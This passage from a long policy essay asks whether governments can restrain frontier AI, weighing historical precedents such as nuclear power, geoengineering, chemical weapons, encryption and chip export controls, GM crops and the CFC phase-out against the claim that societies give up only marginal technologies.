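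Third, restricting a technology early can keep it expensive. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, with each doubling of total output cutting the cost by a similar fraction. If the fraction is 20%, two doublings bring the cost down to 64% of where it began and ten bring it down to 11%. Regulators who stop a technology after two doublings leave it almost six times as expensive as it would have been after ten. It then looks like a poor investment, so fewer people object to the restriction. Korzekwa believes this happened to nuclear power. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering block experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, although showing this would require experiments.

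This mechanism makes premise 2 harder to judge, since a restricted technology may look marginal partly because of the restriction. The mechanism may do less to hold back AI, because developers might make a lot of progress towards dangerous systems through research and testing alone. Korzekwa is unsure how much they learn from releasing their systems to the public.

Finally, governments can't easily tell a real promise from hype. Heninger points out that policymakers don't know AI will bring enormous wealth, only that somebody is telling them so, as promoters of many other technologies did. If a developer promises $1 trillion and a minister thinks there is a 2% chance of getting it, the minister would value the project at $20 billion, minus any risks. A government can therefore decide to restrict a very valuable technology before it exists. The uncertainty shrinks as products start to earn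 money and armies start to use them, which makes restriction harder.

### One stalled field in a growing economy

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger draws a broader conclusion. Heninger thinks AI could stall as undramatically as American nuclear power did, with economic growth somewhat slower than it might have been. An American told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear power plant until 2023 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators made new plants uneconomic, and the economy kept growing through other industries. Heninger admits that the dates are slightly unfair, since a few reactors were started or finished between those years.

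Heninger is arguing against a belief, common among both supporters and critics of AI, that stopping it for long would require a dictatorship or leave humanity in decline. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, is one of the people Heninger quotes. But even Barnett had argued that existing institutions might manage a pause of about 50 years, though he thought a thousand-year pause would require something more drastic. Heninger accepts that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years and is of little use for judging much longer ones.

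Heninger argues that innovation usually depends on a few cities with the right mix of skills, capital and law, and that when a government crushes one of these clusters, it rarely moves intact to a country with looser rules. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Copying an invention is much easier than making it, so a restriction is more likely to prevent a new technology than to contain an existing one. This matters for AI because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like other software.

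Sceptics can accept nearly all of this. The American economy kept growing without new reactors partly because it had coal and gas, as one would expect if reactors were a marginal good. Continued growth shows that the country could bear the restriction, but it doesn't show that the country gave up something central. Heninger's argument is stronger as a point about what people notice. A society that declines to build a new technology keeps everything it already has. It may forgo large gains, but voters may never miss gains they have not experienced. That makes restraint on future AI models politically easier than taking away an existing technology of the same value.

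### Who drives a technology, and why

Harrison's objection to Suleyman, that different forces drove earlier general-purpose technologies, suggests another way to choose precedents. Harrison compares the academic, strategic and commercial value that drove each technology, the lobbying power of the firms involved, and whether ordinary citizens would lose anything from restraint. Harrison also compares the reasons for restraint, such as fear of catastrophe or a visible disaster.

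Geoengineering is a poor match for AI on these criteria, as Harrison acknowledges. Universities ran the cancelled experiments, and a university is more sensitive to public criticism than a large company that has already invested heavily. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research. Genetically modified crops are a closer match. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, yet Europe had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified crops by 1999 and still grows only one.

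Harrison also estimates how much protests raised the probability of each outcome. The estimates are 30–60 percentage points for the halting of SCoPEx, 30–50 for Europe's moratorium on modified crops and 1–15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. These figures deserve little weight, because Harrison reports spending two to four hours on each case and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. The framework is more useful, but it doesn't resolve the sceptics' concern, because its list of drivers includes commercial and strategic value. The relevant value in the framework is what a technology is worth to the people in a position to build it, rather than what it is worth in general.

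### Was anybody tempted?

That question leads to the strongest objection to the case studies. Korzekwa is unsure who could have captured the benefits, so the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Readers can check this for each actor using Heninger's geoengineering study.

| Who might have done it | What they stood to gain | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
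| A worldwide group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | They would first have to agree |
| A large country | Around $10 billion a year, net | Unproven safety and effectiveness |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Sea walls cost the same or less |
| An oil company | Protection for its market, worth perhaps a few billion a year | A backlash from customers and governments |

Geoengineering might bring the world as a whole the equivalent of 1–9% of today's output, which would make it economically central. But for any single country able to act, it was a marginal good even on Heninger's optimistic figures, since $10 billion is only about 0.03% of American national income. The case therefore fits premise 1 quite well.

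Challenge trials are a stronger example. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from their Covid vaccines, and Heninger thinks that launching two months earlier would probably have brought one of them billions more in profit. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing very quickly. Either way, drug companies in general have a great deal to gain from faster approval. They spend billions of dollars a year on trials and still wait for permission, because a company that sells an unapproved drug can lose its business. But the delay usually lasts months or years, and the public eventually gets the drug if it works. This supports the idea that governments can slow a tempting technology, but it is little evidence of whether they could give one up for good.

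The doubt about geoengineering does apply to AI. Companies that build AI expect to sell it, and Korzekwa cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that they believe they can capture much of its value. They don't need to capture most of it, as the American railroads showed. Maas adds in the Verfassungsblog essay that past restraint was easier when a technology's payoff was distant and uncertain and it had no profitable uses in the meantime. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

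Stardust, a geoengineering startup, offers a small test of how much it matters whether a company can capture a technology's value. Its investors are betting that governments will pay for cooling, which would turn a benefit spread over the whole world into revenue for one company. Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner's warning that this kind of funding could "drive the timelines". Restraint on geoengineering may therefore become harder once someone finds a way to profit from it, even though its value to the world has not changed.

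For AI, then, the norms and doubts that held back geoengineering would face much stronger opposition. The mechanism most likely to survive that opposition is a regulator whose approval companies need and whose staff don't share in the profits. Neither case study tested whether a government would create such a regulator and leave it alone once military rivals were pressing ahead.

### When one violation is enough

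Even a restriction that usually works may not be enough. Korzekwa observes that the risks of most technologies grow as people build more of them. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, will think two plants are about twice as bad as one. AI could be different if a single powerful system can cause a global disaster. Suppose 20 developers could build such a system and each has a 95% chance of obeying a ban, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

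A restriction on geoengineering can tolerate violations far more easily. Make Sunsets ignored the prevailing norm, but a few grams of sulphur don't affect the climate. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, calculate that cooling the planet by 1°C by mid-century would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft. They think ten states have the technical ability to do that, and only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. Other countries would see the flights and have years to object.

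How closely AI resembles this depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes an enormous and easily recognised data centre, only a few developers need to comply and inspectors can watch them all. Korzekwa points out, however, that a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. If cheaper methods later allow 100 developers to build such a system, and each is still 95% likely to comply, the chance that they all do falls below 1%.

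## The view that only part of a technology need be restricted

Advocates of restraint can also accept premise 1, that people give up only what they can do without, and dispute premise 4, that giving up frontier AI would mean losing a great deal of value. Few of them want to give up all AI. Under most proposals people would keep the models they have, so they might lose little value even if AI as a whole is economically central. Similarly, modern economies depend on chemistry but can do without nerve gas.

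### What advocates propose to restrict

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to their 2025 book, they say a ban could stop research on more advanced AI without stopping chatbots and self-driving cars. They would also make exceptions for supervised medical AI. They think most people would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. They admit that people would miss out on systems somewhat better than today's but still too weak to be dangerous. Governments could allow more AI work to continue if they had better ways to check what AI chips were doing.

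Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have turned this idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train a comparable model at that scale again, but people could keep using DeepSeek-R1.

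The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a training limit a thousand times as high, 10²⁷ operations, which no model had reached at the time. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ operations a second, and intends both limits as a backstop against superintelligence. Below them, Aguirre would use strict legal liability to discourage systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and capable, and would encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under reliable human control. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes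 of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little", and quotes the economist Michael Webb's informed but untested guess that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of rapid growth.

The case for limiting single applications is older than either proposal. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" in warfare to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Governments could not have kept or even defined such a promise, since an army might have moved its troops on civilian railways. But between 1868 and 1936 they signed treaties on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Scharre and Lamberth point out that none of these treaties was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion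 engine. Weapons such as submarines were easy to define, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of some of the treaties to how armies and navies used the weapons in war.

This precedent supports Aguirre and the draft treaty less than it seems to. A ban on exploding bullets restricts one use of chemistry, and chemists can go on improving everything else. A limit on training computation restricts how capable a model can be, and a more capable model would have been better at many uses. Governments have imposed both kinds of limit, but it is much easier to show that what is given up is marginal when they restrict one use than when they restrict a technology's overall capability.

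### Printing, machinery and encryption

Barnett and colleagues cite three failed restrictions, all partial. The earliest is the control of printing. Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed printers and censored books, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Protestant governments did much the same. In 1557 England's Catholic Crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a near-monopoly on printing. Its Protestant successors kept the system in various forms until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695.

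These governments wanted printing and objected only to certain texts. A censor therefore had to judge each book, and a printer in a more tolerant city could supply whatever the censor refused. Even so, licensing lasted well over a century in England. Protestantism never took hold in Spain or Italy, so licensing did not fail everywhere by Barnett and colleagues' own test, although the Inquisition in those countries policed much more than books.

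Britain's ban on exporting machinery had a different purpose, which was to keep the machines from foreigners, who had no comparable substitute. British manufacturers used them freely. From the middle of the eighteenth century, Parliament outlawed the export of more and more kinds of textile machine, and it did not repeal the ban until 1843. Until 1824 it was also illegal for skilled workers to leave and practise their trades abroad.

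Customs officers could search a ship for a spinning frame, but a mechanic could memorize the design and carry it past them. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. That was almost twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. It is hard to tell how much of this delay the law caused, because American merchants also had to find capital and customers.

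The American controls on encryption are closer to a limit on AI models, because they applied to software and set a numerical threshold. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Until 1996 they could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, though Americans could use longer keys at home. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

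The limit was clear, but faster computers soon made the encryption it allowed useless to customers. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary computers. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and anyone could copy the software. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then closed the case without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which people could legally export and scan.

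In 1993 the government tried another approach, the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Hardly anyone bought it. Barnett and colleagues say the American effort collapsed within five years. That figure is about right for the Clipper Chip, but the government did not lift most of the export controls until 2000.

A finished AI model is as easy to copy as PGP, but training one takes a large number of specialised chips, which PGP did not require. The encryption case is therefore good evidence against trying to contain models that developers have already released, but weaker evidence against limiting the training of new ones.

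### Poison gas and modified crops

The clearest success is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now binds nearly every country. Member governments may not make or keep chemical weapons, and must let inspectors check declared stockpiles and parts of their chemical industries. The chemical industry meanwhile sells trillions of dollars' worth of products a year.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as manufacturing or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The rules are stricter for chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine and protection.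 Inspectors therefore don't have to watch every chemical equally closely.

An earlier treaty shows why the drafters chose such a broad test. In 1899 governments banned only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead. Lamberth and Scharre note that the treaty's wording technically allowed this. A narrow restriction is less burdensome, but it leaves more ways around it.

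Partial limits have also failed because they depended on circumstances. The laws of war let submarines sink merchant ships only after surfacing, giving a warning and taking the crew aboard. In the First World War, Germany at first tried to obey these rules, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in wartime than rules about when to use it. This suggests that a limit on AI should pick out a small part of the technology and restrict it completely.

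Chemical weapons have not disappeared. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023, but Syria's government had used gas against its own people. The weapons also have some military value, because even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. Still, an army that gives up gas keeps its other weapons, and chemical companies can make products such as paint without nerve agents. Sceptics can fairly say that governments again gave up a marginal good. The case supports the view that a central technology can have a marginal part, but it doesn't show that the part of AI people fear is also marginal.

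Genetically modified crops are a harder test because farmers and seed companies elsewhere found them very profitable. Europe effectively stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, and as a result it grew under 100,000 hectares of them in 2018, compared with over 70 million in the United States. The restriction mainly affected cultivation. European drug companies kept using genetic engineering, and farmers kept feeding imported modified soya to their animals. Shoppers lost little, since the main benefit to them would have been slightly cheaper food.

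Gene editing has made the restriction harder to maintain. Older techniques often gave a plant a gene from a species it could not breed with. Newer ones let breeders alter a plant's own genes or add genes from its relatives. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made with the newer techniques. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a different approach. Their *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories.

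- **Category 1** covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. The law will treat them like ordinary plants.
- **Category 2** covers the rest, which stay under the law on modified organisms.

The older law also continues to cover plants with genes from species they could not breed with, and edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, however small the change. According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the older law covers all of these plants.

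The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the change. One was the difficulty of enforcement. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA. The other was that breeders are using the newer techniques to develop crops that resist disease and drought or need less water. The restriction has thus lasted for more than 25 years where inspectors could detect a violation and most Europeans expected little benefit, and legislators are loosening it where neither is true. Because both conditions changed together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

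### Chip exports in late 2026

The American controls on advanced chips are the closest existing thing to a limit on frontier AI, and they rely on an unusually concentrated supply chain. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, TSMC manufactures the great majority of them, and only a few companies, including Nvidia, design them. A government that can influence these companies has far more control over AI hardware than Britain had over spinning machines.

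The controls began in October 2022 and soon closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's H100, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. They have since changed repeatedly. In January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, a later Nvidia chip, and similar products, and began considering each application separately. The bureau grants a licence only if the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and an independent third party has tested the product in the United States. The government also charges a 25% tariff on covered chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips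 Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Tom's Hardware estimates that the H200 performs about six times as well as the H20, which Nvidia had been selling in China, and comes close to the H100. The United States was therefore willing, in early 2026, to license roughly the performance it had barred in 2022. It could do so partly because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted. The bureau's officials said that controls should evolve with the technology and that supervised sales would strengthen American companies.

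Meanwhile, restricted chips have been getting past the controls. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, out of concern that these companies may have obtained Blackwell chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies rent restricted chips remotely, so that no chip has to cross a border. Congress is considering tighter controls, including a bill that would require the government to notify it of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs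 After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025).

China's government has warned companies against buying American chips, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). One likely reason is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to develop chips of their own, which would be a substitute induced by the controls. If the companies succeed, the controls will have weakened the bottleneck they depend on.

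The effect of the controls is unclear. Scher and colleagues guessed in November 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a small lead after three years of controls, although it might have been smaller without them.

But a joint limit on AI would work differently from the current export controls. The United States restricts Chinese access to chips while its own companies build as fast as they can, much as Britain did with textile machines. China therefore has a strong reason to evade the controls, and Nvidia loses money by obeying them. If both governments had agreed to a limit, each would want the other's chips counted and could help find them. Either might still cheat, and Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they want inspectors to locate existing chips as well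 as track new production.

Chips could also help inspectors, because manufacturers can build in a secret code that lets a chip sign its messages. Aguirre describes how a monitoring station could use this to check where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a signal within a thousandth of a second can be no more than about 150 kilometres away. Nobody could have checked the location of a copy of PGP in this way.

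### What separates the cases

| Restriction | How clear the line was | Physical bottleneck | What people could still have | Who restricted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Unclear, since censors judged each text | Licensed presses, but only at home | Approved books | Separate governments | Lasted for generations but leaked |
| Machinery exports | Clear for machines, not for know-how | Weak | Older methods | Britain | Leaked, repealed in 1843 |
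| Encryption exports | Very clear | None | Weak encryption | United States | Mostly lifted by 2000 |
| Chemical weapons | Clear for the worst agents, otherwise by purpose | Some key ingredients | Other weapons and all peaceful chemistry | Nearly every country | Held, with violations |
| Modified crops | Clear for foreign genes, not for small edits | Seed sellers need approval | Ordinary crops and imported feed | European Union | Held, now loosening for edited plants |
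| Advanced chips | Clear but often revised | Very tight | Weaker or Chinese chips, remote access | Mainly the United States | Partly holding |

The encryption controls drew a clear line between what was restricted and what was allowed, but that was not enough to make them hold, and even the bottleneck in the chip industry has not prevented smuggling. The two restrictions that held best, on chemical weapons and modified crops, left people with alternatives that most of them found acceptable. Foreigners who wanted British machines or strong encryption had no legal alternative that was nearly as good. This pattern supports the sceptics, because people lose little from a restriction when they have a good alternative.

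How many countries a restriction needed depended mainly on its aim. European governments could keep modified crops out of their own fields whatever American farmers planted, but the American government could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who could write it themselves. If the worry about AI is that one system anywhere could cause a global disaster, a restriction by one country would have the same weakness as the American limits on encryption. Only the chemical weapons ban combined nearly worldwide membership with inspection, and it restricted something that few governments badly wanted.

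The six cases suggest that a limit on AI training would have two advantages, a measurable threshold and a bottleneck in hardware. Its weak points would be the quality of the permitted alternative and the need for many countries to take part. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since several of the factors occur together.

### A threshold that has to keep moving

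The 40-bit limit became obsolete because computers got faster. A limit on training would have a similar problem, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would therefore take

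10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After a little over four years, the computation needed to train a model that would sit at the treaty's upper limit today falls below 10²², so such a model could escape monitoring altogether. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress brings. Aguirre also admits that limits on computation may have to fall over time or may eventually become irrelevant.

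Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They regret that the ban is needed and expect it to have little effect outside AI, but they concede that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. Their proposal began by leaving most of AI alone, but it would also restrict what some scientists may study.

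Britain's attempt to keep skilled workers at home is a discouraging precedent. However, Slater could go to a country that welcomed him, and a worldwide treaty would leave researchers fewer such countries. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

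### The restricted part may be the most valuable part

Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, have a more basic objection to narrow restriction. They argue that AI tools that help workers can't compete in the long run with agents that replace those workers. In their example, someone has to be there to use a vacuum cleaner, so the supply of people limits how many rooms get cleaned, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If most jobs are like this, a law that allowed tools and banned agents would forbid the most valuable part of AI.

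A simple calculation shows why the last bit of automation could matter so much. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a job, instantly and for free, and a person does the rest. The person's output then rises by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI does half of the work, output can double. At 90% it can rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. At 100%, human labour no longer limits output. On these assumptions, automating the last 1% of the work can add more output than automating the first 99%.

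The calculation overstates the gain to the economy. People don't want a hundred times as many clean rooms, and production also needs materials, energy and time. Much of the dispute over how central frontier AI is concerns how far these limits would hold back growth. But the objection holds even if growth is limited, because it only requires that human involvement cost companies enough that they badly want to remove it, and Aguirre agrees that they do. According to *Keep the Future Human*, AI companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Tool AI might still be an enormous industry, but much of the value that investors hope to capture would come from the forbidden systems.

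The line between permitted and restricted systems could also be hard to maintain. Aguirre warns that improving a system's capability, autonomy or generality tends to improve the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. The line is easier to maintain for chemical weapons, because getting better at making paint doesn't bring a factory closer to making nerve gas.

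Aguirre's main reply is that most of the benefits can wait. Better tools could speed up medical research even without machines that replace the researchers. Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later than they would with such machines, and calls this "a real cost", but thinks almost everyone would still get the benefits eventually if people first learned to build more powerful systems safely. Someone seriously ill now would have good reason to disagree. A company that expects to lead the market now might also object, because it may not be the one that profits later.

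Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a machine that kills everyone. On this view, sceptics have overestimated the forgone value by leaving out the danger. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of destroying everything it values, worth *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

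If the chance of disaster were 10%, the benefit would have to be worth more than a ninth of everything at stake to justify building. A government that accepted this estimate might see the restricted part of AI as having negative value, and premise 1 would then give it no reason to build. A government that thought disaster very unlikely would expect an enormous benefit. How much a government thinks it would lose under a narrow restriction therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

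A restriction on level also costs little at first, but the loss grows as the models people could otherwise have had improve. If newer models would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, output without the restriction would be about 10% higher after ten years and 35% higher after thirty. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, so a restriction that was marginal when governments adopted it could become very expensive while it was still in force.

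## Were the four goods marginal before they were given up?

The four precedents support the sceptics only if the people who gave these goods up expected to lose little. For civilian goods, a reasonable measure is the expected yearly loss as a share of national income. Fogel estimated that doing without railroads would have cost the United States at most 4.7%, so a loss above 1% can count as large and a loss below 0.1% as marginal, with a grey area in between. Nobody calculates such a figure for weapons, so the test for them is whether a government's advisers thought the weapon could do something important that its other weapons could not.

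### What people expected to lose without CFCs

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs, argued against quick restrictions. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that a DuPont spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year and employed over 200,000 people. The $8 billion was about 0.5% of American output, which is in the grey area. But it seems closer to total value than to forgone value, since few refrigerator factories would have closed for lack of one coolant.

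CFCs were easier to give up in spray cans than in other uses. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its sprays, other companies followed, and the US government banned most such uses in 1978. The alternatives were so much cheaper that manufacturers in Mexico switched as well, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Most of Europe went on using CFCs in sprays, so it could still make this easy cut in 1987.

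CFCs were harder to give up in cooling. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories made in 1987 used them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In the mid-1990s, Americans still had 160 million home refrigerators and 140 million vehicle air conditioners that ran on CFCs, according to the same paper's *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. Yet the chemicals were cheap. According to figures in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, the world produced about a million tonnes in 1986. At the prices Andersen and colleagues give, $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, that comes to less than $2 billion, or roughly 0.01% of world output. As with electricity, such a small share is a poor guide to what a sudden ban would do.

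The governments that met in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by 50%, not to ban them suddenly. Industry expected a freeze on the three main CFCs to cost Americans about $180 million a year by the mid-1990s, according to *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a Reagan Library folder of papers for a White House meeting of Ronald Reagan's advisers four months before the signing. In December 1987, Kevin Fay, who ran an alliance of CFC producers and users, told the Los Angeles Times, in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, that the treaty's 50% cut would cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010. The following August, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) gave estimates for options ranging from a freeze to an eventual American cut of 80%.

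Later forecasts covered a complete phase-out. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) gives one. A much higher one comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, in *The High Cost Of Cool*.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost to the United States | Rough share of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, May 1987 | Freeze | $180 million a year | 0.004% a year |
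| Fay's alliance, December 1987 | 50% cut | $5.5 billion by 2010 | 0.005% a year |
| EPA, August 1988 | Freeze, up to an 80% cut | $7–65 billion in present value, through 2075 | 0.1–1.2% of a single year's output, in total |
| National Academies, 1992 | Full phase-out, without scrapped equipment | $2 billion a year | 0.03% a year |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute, before the 1996 ban | Full phase-out, cooling equipment only | $44.5–99.4 billion over ten years | 0.06–0.14% a year |

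Only the upper end of the last estimate reaches the grey area. The others are so low mainly because CFCs made up a tiny part of the price of the products that contained them. If a refrigerator held a kilogram of CFCs costing $1.50, a substitute at five times the price would have added $6 to a product that sold for hundreds of dollars.

Some uses looked irreplaceable at the time, though the averages don't show this. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a group of cabinet members and senior advisers, told Reagan that CFC-113, a solvent, had defence uses with "currently no available substitutes". The Defense and Commerce departments wanted to leave it out of the first automatic cut, but Reagan chose the option that included it. He therefore accepted a limit on a chemical that the military said it could not yet replace. However, the cut was 20% and several years away, and other users of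 CFC-113 could make most of the reduction.

Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also weighed the cost of cutting CFCs against the harm the cuts would prevent. It used a government forecast that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent nearly a million American deaths from skin cancer, and put the ratio of benefits to costs at about 100 to 1. By that calculation, the cuts would have been worthwhile even at fifty times the expected cost. According to DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, such economic arguments played a significant part in the decision. So the administration had a reason to act that didn't depend on CFCs being marginal. But this doesn't show that it would have paid fifty times as much, and premise 1 is about what governments do when the cost is high.

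Congress and the courts had also made it harder to do nothing. After an environmental group sued the EPA, a court ordered the agency to decide by December 1987 whether the United States needed more domestic rules. The Domestic Policy Council warned Reagan that cuts by the United States alone would put American companies at a disadvantage. Without a treaty, those companies might have faced a stricter domestic law while their foreign rivals faced no limits.

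### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

Whether the goods were marginal depends partly on what counts as a substitute. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

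According to a White House background paper from May 1987, companies still had to find a manufacturing process with less toxic waste, run toxicity tests lasting three or four years, build full-scale plants and wait for customers to redesign their products. The paper estimated that this would take at least five to ten years, with ten more likely. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite later projections of five to ten times. Success was also uncertain. In 1988 DuPont's environmental manager, Joseph Steed, told the Los Angeles Times that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont warned that if alternatives were late, people might see "changes in everyday living", such as office buildings with windows that opened (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

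Governments could still sign the Montreal Protocol, because half of the cuts didn't need new chemicals. The EPA thought that users could quickly avoid more than half of the damage, measured by how much ozone each chemical destroys, and do much of this for under 15 cents per kilogram of CFCs saved. They could plug leaks, recycle coolant and clean circuit boards differently. In 1987, mechanics refilling a car's air conditioner routinely let the leftover coolant escape, because it was too cheap to be worth saving.

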